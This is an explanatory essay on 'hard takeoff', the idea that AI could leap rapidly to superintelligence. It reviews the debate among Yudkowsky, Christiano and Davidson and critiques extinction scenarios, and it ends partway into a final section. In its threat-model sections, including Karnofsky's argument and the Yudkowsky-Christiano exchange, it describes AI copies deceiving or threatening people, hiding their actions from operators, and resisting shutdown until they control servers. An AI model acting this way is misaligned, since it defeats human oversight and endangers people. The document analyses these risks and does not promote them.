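# Hard takeoff: whether advanced AI could jump suddenly in capability, and whether software offers any precedent

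## What a hard takeoff is

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence rises from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes to months, too fast for anyone outside the project to respond. A soft takeoff is the same rise spread over years or decades. Either would end in superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built such a system, so all writing on the subject is forecast and argument, and forecasters disagree about whether a rise this fast is likely or even possible. In the worst scenario, the AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and leaves the Earth uninhabitable.

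The term is loosely defined. LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate has taken place, gives "minutes, days, or months" for a hard takeoff in its entry on the subject. The duration matters because it determines how long people have to correct mistakes. According to a textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, if AI improves slowly, developers who find a problem in their safety methods can adjust them before AI becomes much more powerful. In a hard takeoff, they would have little or no time to do so.

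### Origins of the idea

The basic argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000, but no one did. His argument gives a reason to expect this loop but doesn't establish how fast it would run, a gap that later writers have spent decades trying to fill. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, a few rounds could take half a century.

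Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, added the idea that the change would be fast. By his own account in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first wrote in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983 about the "Singularity", a point beyond which existing models of the future stop working. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He thought the change would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution and might surprise the researchers who set it off. Good had called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not pursue that condition, but Vinge did, and he doubted that any such machine would remain a human tool.

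In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a soft takeoff as a transition that takes years, with a beginning and end that people might still dispute. He described a hard takeoff as one that takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors, and compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake. He also said that the Singularity might never happen, and listed the failure of large software projects among the signs that it was not coming.

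"FOOM" is more or less a synonym for hard takeoff. AISafety.info, an introductory website, suggests that the word imitates the sound of a substance expanding all at once. It is associated with a debate in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which ran mainly on the blog Overcoming Bias, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They disagreed about more than speed. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to outstrip the whole world's ability to control it. Hanson thought no one project would pull so far ahead of the rest, though he argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in months. Yudkowsky originally expected the leap to come from an AI that improves itself, but he now thinks ordinary improvement by human engineers might produce a large enough leap first.

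### Clock time, trend breaks and the economy

People who argue about takeoff speed are often measuring different things. The simplest measure is clock time, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* when he asked how long it would take to get from a roughly human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, lists his three categories. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one lasts minutes to days. The term "hard takeoff" usually covers all of Bostrom's fast category and the short end of his moderate one.

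Bostrom also wrote down what the duration depends on:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. Doubling the effort at constant recalcitrance doubles the rate of progress. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the effort starts to come from the AI itself, so making the system smarter also increases the effort going into improving it. Growth is then at least exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, but the pace doesn't change if recalcitrance rises as fast as the effort. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely. The writer of the notes did not think the argument held, and considered the most controversial step to be the assumption that rapid progress before the crossover would either become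 explosive by itself or bring the crossover close.

Measuring a takeoff in clock time requires a starting point and an end point, and neither is clearly defined. AI will probably pass people in some kinds of work long before others, so two observers could date "human level" years apart.

A second measure is based on a break in a trend rather than on elapsed time. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the competing usages, uses a definition from the researcher Katja Grace. An advance is a discontinuity if it pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would predict, and its size is the number of years of earlier progress that it achieves in one step. Researchers have measured past technologies this way, and a later section gives the results. Progress without such steps is continuous, whether it is fast or slow.

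The third measure is the growth of the whole economy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Statisticians already measure output, but it can respond late to progress in AI. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI might improve steadily for years while it makes up a tiny part of the economy, then appear in the figures for gross domestic product as a sudden surge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, describes the opposite case, in which AI improves rapidly inside laboratories but barely affects the economy because nobody has deployed the new systems yet. Outsiders would then have very little evidence of the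 improvement.

### Why "slow takeoff" misleads

Christiano's use of "slow" has caused much confusion. At growth of about 3 percent a year, world output takes more than twenty years to double, but a takeoff that is slow by his definition could include a doubling in four years and, soon after, another in one. AISafety.info notes that he predicts a slow takeoff and also thinks an intelligence explosion "very likely". These views seem contradictory only if "slow" is taken to mean a length of time.

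Tom Davidson, who has modelled takeoff from trends in computing power, considers the phrase a misnomer. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expects about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The post compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only a little higher or lower than the points next to it, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely.

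How long a takeoff lasts is separate from when it starts, although "slow takeoff" sounds like a claim that powerful AI is far away. One person might expect nothing until 2060 and then a rise lasting a week, while another might expect a five-year rise beginning next year. It is clearer to reserve "hard" and "soft" for how long the rise takes, and "discontinuous" and "continuous" for whether it contains a step.

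### How AI and ordinary software reach the world

A modern AI system, or model, is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until its output improves. Nobody programs its abilities line by line. Training takes computing power, or "compute", and Sarma and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. The chips that trained a model can then run many copies of it. An overhang is an unused stock of some resource that a new method could exploit at once.

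Researchers track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. MMLU, for example, consists of exam questions in dozens of subjects. GPT-3 answered about 44 percent correctly in 2020. By 2024 several models had passed 86 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent that human experts score. When models score near the maximum, a benchmark can no longer separate a good model from a better one, which is one reason researchers combine many benchmarks into a single capability index.

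AI can now do some of the coding and experiment design that make up a large part of AI research. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. An intelligence explosion, as the term is now used, is recursive self-improvement that produces years of progress in months or less.

Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and society after its invention, happens on a different timescale from gains in capability. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, yet Sarma and colleagues also cite research on the Danish labour market that found minimal economic effects through early 2024. Reorganising a hospital or an insurance office around a new tool takes far longer than signing up for it.

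Programmers of ordinary software write instructions, test them and release a numbered version, often to a small share of users first. Some people install it that day and some never do. Faults appear when people use the program in conditions that no tester thought of. Users complain, or the program sends the programmers a crash report. The programmers trace the fault to particular lines of code, write a correction (a patch) and distribute it. If the patch makes things worse, they can usually go back to the earlier version. This process works because most faults do limited damage and the program stays much the same while people repair it.

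Like other software, AI models are released, adopted and repaired, but with some differences. When a model produces bad output, its developers can rarely trace the problem to a faulty line of code, so they train the model further or add filters. They can also use a model inside the company, for research and other work, before any customer sees it.

### The same gain in three shapes

Suppose a capability index puts AI of roughly human level at 100 and superintelligence at 227, and has risen by one point a month for years. These numbers and those in the table below are invented. In the first column, that pace continues. In the second, AI does more and more of the research, and each month's gain is double the last. In the third, the index keeps rising by one point a month for six months, and then a new method raises it to 227 in a day.

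| Month | Steady rise | Accelerating curve | Single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 2 | 102 | 103 | 102 |
| 3 | 103 | 107 | 103 |
| 4 | 104 | 115 | 104 |
| 5 | 105 | 131 | 105 |
| 6 | 106 | 163 | 106 |
| 7 | 107 | 227 | 227 |

The steady rise is a soft takeoff, and it reaches 227 after ten years and seven months. An observer who tests the newest model every month sees a one-point gain each time, and people discover a model's faults while its successors are still similar to it.

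The accelerating curve gains the full 127 points in seven months. In month two it is only one point above the steady line, a difference that the noise in any real benchmark would hide. By month four the gap is eleven points, and the observer can be fairly sure that something has changed. But the curve has gained only 15 points by then, with three months left, and more than half of the total gain comes in the final month. Measured by elapsed time, this is a hard takeoff, even though the curve has no step in it.

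In the single-step case, the observer's readings for the first six months are the same as in the steady-rise case, so the observer cannot tell from them that a jump is coming. The index then gains 121 points, about ten years of progress at the old rate.

Whether the accelerating curve contains a "break" depends on how the observer extrapolates and what the developer publishes. In month six, someone who assumes the old pace of one point a month expects 164 next but finds 227, a gap that would take more than five years to cover at that pace. Someone who has noticed that the monthly gain is doubling expects 227. If the company releases one model at the start and the next in month seven, the public sees only 100 and then 227, and cannot tell the curve from the step. Economic statistics would not help much, since seven months is a short time for firms to buy a new system, test it and change how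 they work.

### Three views

Yudkowsky and others think a sudden jump in capability is likely. Christiano and Davidson expect a rise that is continuous but still very fast. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, even if progress in the laboratory is quick. These groups disagree about how often technologies advance in sudden jumps, whether AI that does AI research would keep speeding up or run short of hardware, data and ideas, and how much warning people would get. Sceptics find nothing resembling a hard takeoff in the history of ordinary software, but there is also disagreement about whether that history is the right precedent.

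## The case for a sudden jump in capability

Yudkowsky argued for a hard takeoff in his 2008 debate with Hanson and developed the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). In 2025 he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated it for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument is that AI could leap ahead before it does any research on itself, and that AI doing such research would improve at a runaway pace. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the debate as a computer model, treats these two claims separately. According to its summary, Christiano also expects runaway self-improvement, but not the earlier leap.

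### Apes and humans

The main evidence that intelligence can jump comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA, and their brains have the same major parts, though a human brain is roughly four times as large. People have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees have nothing that resembles engineering. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in a mind's design can enormously increase what it can do. In 2008 he said this evidence only "lightly suggests" a threshold.

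By 2013 Yudkowsky was using the fossil record to ask whether better brains became steadily harder to produce. If they had, each improvement should have taken much longer than the one before. But the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the next, to modern humans, about 1.8 million. The human brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had brought little benefit, more efficient wiring would have let the brain shrink. Instead it grew, much as people may spend more on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. Yudkowsky concludes that better wiring made additional brain tissue more valuable, though he admits that very little can be inferred from this about how much more.

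Selection for intelligence may also have strengthened over time, as our ancestors competed less on strength and more on wits. In that case, diminishing returns might not be visible in the fossil record. Yudkowsky answers with population genetics. A mutation that raises its carrier's reproductive success by a fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population. If each improvement had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, most would have died out and brains would have almost stopped evolving. This limits how far the reproductive advantage can have fallen, but the gain in thinking ability could have fallen further if, for example, mates strongly preferred partners who were only slightly cleverer.

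Christiano objects that evolution was not selecting for technology. Chimpanzees are bad at science because no ancestor of theirs left more offspring by being good at it, and human science is a side effect of abilities that evolved for other reasons. A quantity that nobody is trying to increase can change abruptly. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find moderately useful designs before extremely useful ones. In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky granted that progress should look at least somewhat different when people aim for general ability, and that the way developers train AI may differ from evolution. But he argued that humans prove that somewhere among the possible designs "you move a bump and get a lump of capability". Natural selection added a fairly small number of genes, each useful for chipping stone or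 outwitting rivals, and the resulting animal could do nuclear physics.

I find this reply only half successful as a defence of a sudden jump.

 

The reply shows that such a design exists, but not how many moderately useful systems developers will build before they reach it. Language models are already moderately useful, although they have come nowhere near producing the doubling of world output in Christiano's definition.

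Another objection, made in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, is that individual brains improved gradually, and progress took off when culture let each generation keep what earlier ones had learned. On this view, the earlier limit on passing on knowledge was peculiar to human history, so removing it tells us little about AI. Yudkowsky had anticipated a version of this argument, in which language was a gain that a species can make only once. He replied that humans may have made only a small part of the possible gain, since people still cannot copy a skill from one brain to another, whereas AI systems might be able to. He also conceded that going from no sharing of knowledge to a little could matter far more than going from a little to almost perfect sharing.

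*continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that there must have been simple changes that made apes much better at accumulating culture, because humans evolved. For AI, the important question is whether developers would overlook equally simple changes for years and then stumble on one, which the argument from evolution can't settle.

### Abilities that work only together

Capability could jump suddenly if several abilities are almost useless until the last of them is in place. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the example of whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain. A simulation that is 99 percent finished would probably have far less than 99 percent of the person's abilities.

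Yudkowsky's sketch of how human intelligence arose starts with perception, concepts, memory for events and practical skills, all of which chimpanzees have, and adds the ability to reflect on one's own thinking. He acknowledged in 2008 that evolution could not have built a mind that didn't work until its last part was added, because every intermediate animal had to survive and breed. Engineers, though, can spend years on a machine that doesn't work yet.

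Thresholds can also lie in the world rather than in the AI. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky describes an AI that can conceal 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators. It has reason to behave well, because they would catch it if it didn't. Once it can conceal everything, that reason disappears, so a small gain in skill could completely change its behaviour. Regulation and slow adoption could create a similar threshold for economic growth. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely speeds up vaccination if most of the delay comes from approval. Yudkowsky therefore expects the economy to grow at about its usual rate until an AI can get around such obstacles altogether.

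Christiano replied that if general ability is so useful, developers would pursue it early and accept systems that are slow or expensive, so the first general AI would be weak. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true", but he expected someone to get excited by the result and give the system a hundred times as much computing power. He said it does not follow from Christiano's argument that the next stage would take years.

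How much the final breakthrough adds also depends on how many remain. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* counts about three major approaches in the history of AI so far, and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs. If only a handful remain, the last one could greatly increase AI's capability, but the last of a hundred would probably add little to a system that was already almost as capable. Nobody can reliably count the remaining breakthroughs in advance.

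### Unused computing power

An overhang of available computing power could turn slow progress into fast progress without any new idea. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents a large number. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, fifty years of work would take five. Each later improvement to its program would also be worth more, because it would apply to 10,000 times as much hardware. Yudkowsky contrasted a program that might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes with human ancestors, whose brains took five million years to grow about fivefold.

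Yudkowsky suspected a second kind of overhang, in speed. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor carries out billions of steps. He calculated that if people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10¹² remarks. A 2013 processor could perform about 10¹⁴ steps in sequence in a day. The comparison suggests that, with the right program, existing computers might think much faster than people, but it doesn't show how fast, because these steps are far simpler than remarks.

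The objection is that the first human-level AI may already be using much of the available hardware. A company already buying all the chips it can get does not have 10,000 times as many idle. Yudkowsky considered this in 2013 and could not rule it out. He replied that an AI needing so much hardware would probably have an inefficient program with more room for improvement, but said he was "generally uncertain about this point". Some overhang would still remain, because the chips used to train a model can afterwards run many copies of it.

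### One insight that opens others

Evolution works through small variations on existing organisms. It has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, because a partly formed wheel is rarely useful. An engineer can picture the finished wheel and build it. Yudkowsky expects an AI that understands the principles of its own design to have a similar advantage, since one principle can lead it to many improvements that trial and error would miss.

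Yudkowsky drew a comparison with chess. A program that searches through possible moves usually needs exponentially more computing power to keep raising its rating at a steady pace, whereas people seem to improve steadily with study because they learn the regularities of the game. In AI, he thought the decisive insight would be an understanding of AI theory good enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. He expected the real takeoff to begin there, though he allowed that a chain of smaller improvements might lead up to it.

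One reader objected at the time that waiting for an AI capable of rewriting a textbook might give people years or decades of warning. Another predicted that the program would be small and already efficient, and that most of the mind would consist of learned numbers too tangled for anyone, including the AI, to redesign. This is a fair description of modern models. A third replied that an AI could build a better successor instead of editing itself. That is still a valid answer, but training a successor takes time and a great deal of computing power, unlike editing a few lines of code.

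### What reinvested thinking earns

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* asks how much an AI gains by using its thinking to improve its thinking. Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking bricks of uranium and graphite. The reaction would die out if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced, was below one, and grow exponentially if it was above one.

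Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrive late. If *k* had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes and how much it returns.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI. In a "fizzle", *k* is below one because each further gain takes exponentially more effort, and a million copies of a genius accomplish only a little more than a single copy would. In a "combustion", *k* is slightly above one, AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson. In an "explosion", *k* is well above one and each round is short.

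Yudkowsky favours the idea of an intelligence explosion because humanity has never been able to use its gains to improve the brain itself. Farming, science and computers all came from people whose brains stayed much the same, so historical growth rates may not apply once the researchers themselves improve. The economist Robert Lucas had made a similar point about inflation and unemployment, whose relationship changed when the US Federal Reserve tried to exploit it, because firms and workers adjusted their expectations. Hanson objected that it is far too easy to invent new theories about unfamiliar events, and that people should first test them where there is plenty of data. Yudkowsky conceded that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions, but he thought all the factors missing from Hanson's estimates pointed towards faster growth.

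Yudkowsky also expects an AI to choose improvements with quick returns. An investment that grows by 0.1 percent an hour, with the gains reinvested, multiplies about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold at the end of the year. An AI would therefore rewrite its program or rent computers before waiting for a new chip factory. But he did not commit to how long it would take to get from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence, which might be "months or years, or days or seconds".

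Christiano expects developers to build AI that is moderately good at improving itself before they build AI that excels at it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky answers that a reactor with a *k* of 0.999 behaves completely differently from one with a *k* of 1.001. That is true in the long run, but at 1.001 output takes almost 700 rounds to double. This would take about twelve minutes if each round lasted a second, but nearly sixty years if each round meant training a new model for a month. The comparison supports a sudden jump only if rounds are very short or *k* keeps rising.

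### The narrow path to a soft takeoff

Yudkowsky does expect *k* to rise, because a smarter AI should be better at finding improvements. In 2008 he compared this to reinvesting the interest from a bond, which produces exponential growth, rather than spending it and getting the same income every year. He argued that if progress is already roughly exponential with human researchers, it would be odd for the curve to keep its shape once the researchers themselves are improving. It should either level off quickly or rise sharply. A soft takeoff would require improvements to become harder to find at almost exactly the rate at which the AI became better at finding them, through every change of hardware and method. He compared this to passing through a keyhole and thought it was unlikely.

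Yudkowsky later added that an AI improving slowly and steadily would already be moving towards the region of fast improvement. He also pointed out that many projects will try to reach superintelligence, so if one approach needs centuries, a project that starts later with a faster approach will overtake it.

AI's rise to superintelligence could be spread over years even if the time it takes to double in ability isn't exactly constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence is ten doublings of ability above human level and that the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the whole rise takes about two years, and the last eight doublings take only six months. If each takes twice as long, the rise takes about a thousand years. But if each takes 10 percent less time than the last, the rise takes about six and a half years, and if each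 takes 10 percent more, about sixteen. Over many more doublings, even small changes like these would add up, so the doubling time would have to stay closer to constant.

A reader raised a related objection in 2008, asking how Yudkowsky could say that a takeoff might take an hour or a day but not six months when he had also said that nobody could calculate its course. Yudkowsky replied that someone who cannot predict an asteroid's exact path can still estimate how small a gap it would have to pass through to hit the Earth. Similarly, he argued, the speeds at which people can comfortably follow events are a small part of all possible speeds, so an AI will probably be much slower or much faster.

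The reader answered that AI does not start at a random speed, because people do all the early work, perhaps for many years, and AI continues to depend on the human economy for parts. This seems the better argument for the early stages, since it gives a reason to expect a human pace then. It is weaker once AI does most of the research. A six-month rise would also count as a hard takeoff by the usual definition, so the main question is whether Yudkowsky can rule out a rise lasting years, and he has no calculation that does so.

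### The argument restated for language models

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers its title question "Probably". It accepts that AI progress looks gradual by some measures, such as the length of tasks AI can complete, which has risen along a fairly smooth exponential curve. But smooth growth in one quantity can produce an abrupt change in another. In a nuclear pile, adding a little uranium can smoothly raise *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, from just below one to just above it, and a chain reaction that had been dying out starts to grow exponentially.

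The supplement suggests several thresholds that language models might cross. Making models three or four times larger might be enough, as a similar increase in size seems to have been for brains. Better long-term memory or the ability to keep learning might make existing abilities work together. AI might become able to build smarter AI, which would then build even smarter AI. Or progress might need a new architecture and another decade of research.

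Size alone looks like the weakest candidate for the cause of a sudden jump. *If Anyone Builds It* gives 1.5 billion adjustable numbers for GPT-2 and an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, a 1,200-fold increase in four years. That is about five successive fourfold increases. The models became much more useful, but none of these increases produced a jump like the one from apes to humans. Adjustable numbers aren't equivalent to brain tissue, so a threshold could still exist at some larger size.

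Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody knows where the thresholds are or how close current AI is to them. They also concede that the changes that transformed human life may not be thresholds for AI at all, since language models had some knowledge of language and science from the start. They consider a fast takeoff "decently likely", but say their main conclusion, that superintelligence would kill everyone, doesn't depend on one. It requires only that AI keep improving until it surpasses people. They use the possibility of a fast takeoff mainly as a reason to act early, because there may be little time left once AI is slightly better than people at everything.

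The claim that one AI would pull ahead of all the others needs further assumptions. Yudkowsky listed conditions that would favour this, including few leading projects, secret research and an algorithmic improvement that no rival has. A project with a seven-day lead could become strong enough to stop its competitors if most of the gain comes in the final days. But one project may be unable to take off alone if AI systems can easily trade improvements or if many projects advance together. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the 2025 book, reports that most researchers who worry about AI takeover are much less convinced that a single system will suddenly overpower everyone. Even supporters of *AI 2027*, which the review calls a relatively extreme scenario, expect several competing AIs to become more capable and more power-seeking over several years.

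## How a sudden jump could make the Earth uninhabitable

A jump in capability would not harm anyone by itself. To make the Earth uninhabitable, the AI would have to pursue goals its makers did not intend and gain enough power to overcome human resistance. It would then have to run an industry that builds more of itself and changes the environment beyond what people can survive.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine chains of this kind and insist that every step needs its own evidence, because support for one step doesn't carry over to the next. If each of five steps had an 80 percent chance (an invented figure) of following from the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 33 percent chance. At 50 percent a step, the chain would have a 3 percent chance. Other routes may lead to the same end, so the total chance of disaster may be higher than the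 chance of any one route. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a detailed extinction story in their book, but in *Resources for Part II*, a page of the book's online supplement, they say that it isn't a prediction and that the future could go many other ways.

### Goals that nobody chose

In a late-2025 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, Soares explained why he expects AI to end up with the wrong goals. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people invented contraception. Humans had evolved drives, such as a taste for rich food, that once went along with leaving more descendants. Soares expects training to have a similar effect on AI. He points to chatbots that were trained to be helpful but encouraged teenagers to take their own lives, even though the same chatbots say, when asked, that they shouldn't. These cases show that training can produce behavior its developers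 didn't intend. But a chatbot that goes wrong in a long conversation doesn't necessarily have a lasting goal, and the scenario requires an AI that pursues one for months or years.

Soares answers the common objection that the scenario assumes a wish to destroy by arguing that humanity could die as a side effect, much as builders kill ants when they put up a skyscraper. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a comparison of three visions of AI's future, quotes a similar statement from his institute that such an AI would wipe people out "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations". Sienicki and Sienicki agree that disaster doesn't require malice, since extra resources and continued operation could help an AI achieve many different goals. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI need not seek power. Soares doesn't think it's impossible to give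 AI the right goals. He compares today's developers to medieval alchemists trying to turn lead into gold, which nuclear physics eventually made possible at great expense.

### Power over people who resist

An AI could be brilliant at mathematics and still have little influence outside the computers it runs on. Sienicki and Sienicki describe what else it would need to act on its own in the world, including freedom to act without approval at every stage, access to tools, the ability to keep operating, and some skill at strategy. An AI could do great harm without all of these, since a malicious user could direct a system that has little autonomy.

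In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky asks whether AI systems could win if they attacked people, leaving aside why they might. Bostrom had argued that a superintelligence could make better plans than people, break into their computers and design better weapons. Karnofsky thinks AI of merely human ability would be dangerous enough because there could be so much of it. He assumes that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware.

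Karnofsky argues that even without bodies, the copies could resist people's attempts to switch off their servers. They could pay, deceive or threaten people into helping them, and could operate robots remotely. They might behave well until they controlled some servers that nobody could easily shut down. He doesn't expect competition between companies to protect people if the companies' AI systems side with one another. He doesn't rely on warning signs either, since civil wars have those too and can still break out quickly.

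The estimate of how many copies there could be is more convincing than the account of how they would win. Karnofsky calls his detailed account "necessarily speculative", and it requires a huge population of AI systems to coordinate while hiding its plans from the companies that run it. If they managed that, several hundred million skilled workers would be a formidable opponent.

### Factories take longer than software

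Even an AI that nobody could stop would need mines, power stations and factories, which take years to build. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) accept this in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note for the group Forethought. They expect rapid industrial growth to start after an intelligence explosion and to proceed more slowly than the intelligence explosion itself. AI would first direct human workers, so it could start with existing factories. Robot factories that need no people would come next, followed by nanotechnology, here meaning machines that build things with atomic precision.

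The newsletter version, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, gives two reasons for the slower pace. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology may take one to four years. Software is also much quicker to copy. Even with a perfect robot design, manufacturers would need years to produce millions of robots.

Estimates of how fast the economy could eventually grow vary widely. In an interview with Forethought, the physicist Damon Binder used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate that an economy would double roughly once a year if labour were free. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week. No human economy has grown at close to either rate.

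If the number of factories doubled every year, AI software could go from human level to superintelligence in months while the physical changes took a decade or more. The objection therefore rules out a ruined planet within weeks, unless factories can copy themselves far faster than Binder estimates, but it doesn't rule out a loss of control within weeks. If people lost control first, the remaining years would be of little use because they could no longer intervene.

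### Heat the planet cannot shed

Soares argues that most goals are easier to achieve in a transformed world, and that "most transformations of the world aren't survivable" because people can live only in a narrow range of conditions. This argument doesn't depend on any particular weapon or poison. An AI that ran industry without regard for people would have no reason to keep the temperature, the air or the supply of farmland within the range they need.

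Temperature is the easiest of these to calculate. Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts human energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the sunlight reaching the Earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. The planet reflects 30 percent of that sunlight and absorbs the other 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Human power use would have to grow about 600-fold, or a little over nine doublings, to equal a tenth of the absorbed sunlight.

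The hotter a planet is, the more it radiates, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. From this, Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive a formula for the warming, which amounts to:

warming = T × [(1 + waste heat / absorbed sunlight)^¼ − 1]

Here T is the present average surface temperature, 288 kelvin or about 15 °C. The formula gives these results:

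| Doublings of power use | Power (watts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1% | 0.8 °C |
| 9 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 8% | 6 °C |
| 10 | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 17% | 11 °C |
| 12 | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ | 68% | 40 °C |

Extra heat equal to a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would warm the planet by just under 7 °C. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6 °C might make biodiversity collapse worldwide, and that a rise of 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for humans and many other mammals. With a rise of around 42 °C, the planet could begin to lose its water.

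At the industrial era's average growth of about 2 percent a year, nine doublings would take more than 300 years. They would take nine years if power use doubled every year, and nine months if it doubled every month. Three more doublings would raise the warming from 6 °C to about 40 °C. But after the first six, the warming would be less than 1 °C, and the industry would be using 64 times as much energy as the world does today. People would notice the industry long before they noticed the heat, so the scenario assumes that they could see it growing and could not stop it.

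The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam therefore regard its results as underestimates. When they applied it to a forecast of waste heat in the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gave 0.36 °C of warming, against roughly 0.5 °C in detailed climate simulations. But the formula gives the temperature the planet would eventually reach. Oceans take years to warm, so with monthly doublings the climate would lag well behind the factories.

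The starting point matters too. The table begins with all the power people use today. A new robot industry that started with 1 percent of that would need almost seven extra doublings to reach the same level.

Finding the energy would be harder still. An industry using power at a tenth of the rate at which the Earth absorbs sunlight would take less than two years to use up all the coal, oil, gas and uranium that Nachtrieb and Smith list. Fusion fuel from seawater would last far longer, but fusion is not yet in commercial use. Solar power would heat the planet less, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Perfect solar panels supplying the same power would warm the Earth by about 2 °C instead of 7 °C, but they would cover an area equal to about a quarter of all land, and real panels would need several times as much. An industry could therefore avoid much of the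 heat by covering farmland with panels. It could also move into space, which might keep the Earth cool.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grew by 15 percent a year, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years, even without a sudden jump in AI capability. But they take that growth rate from AI's electricity demand and apply it to all human energy use, although by their own figures AI consumed only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. The result shows how quickly exponential growth reaches physical limits, but it is not a plausible forecast.

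### Whether an AI would spare people

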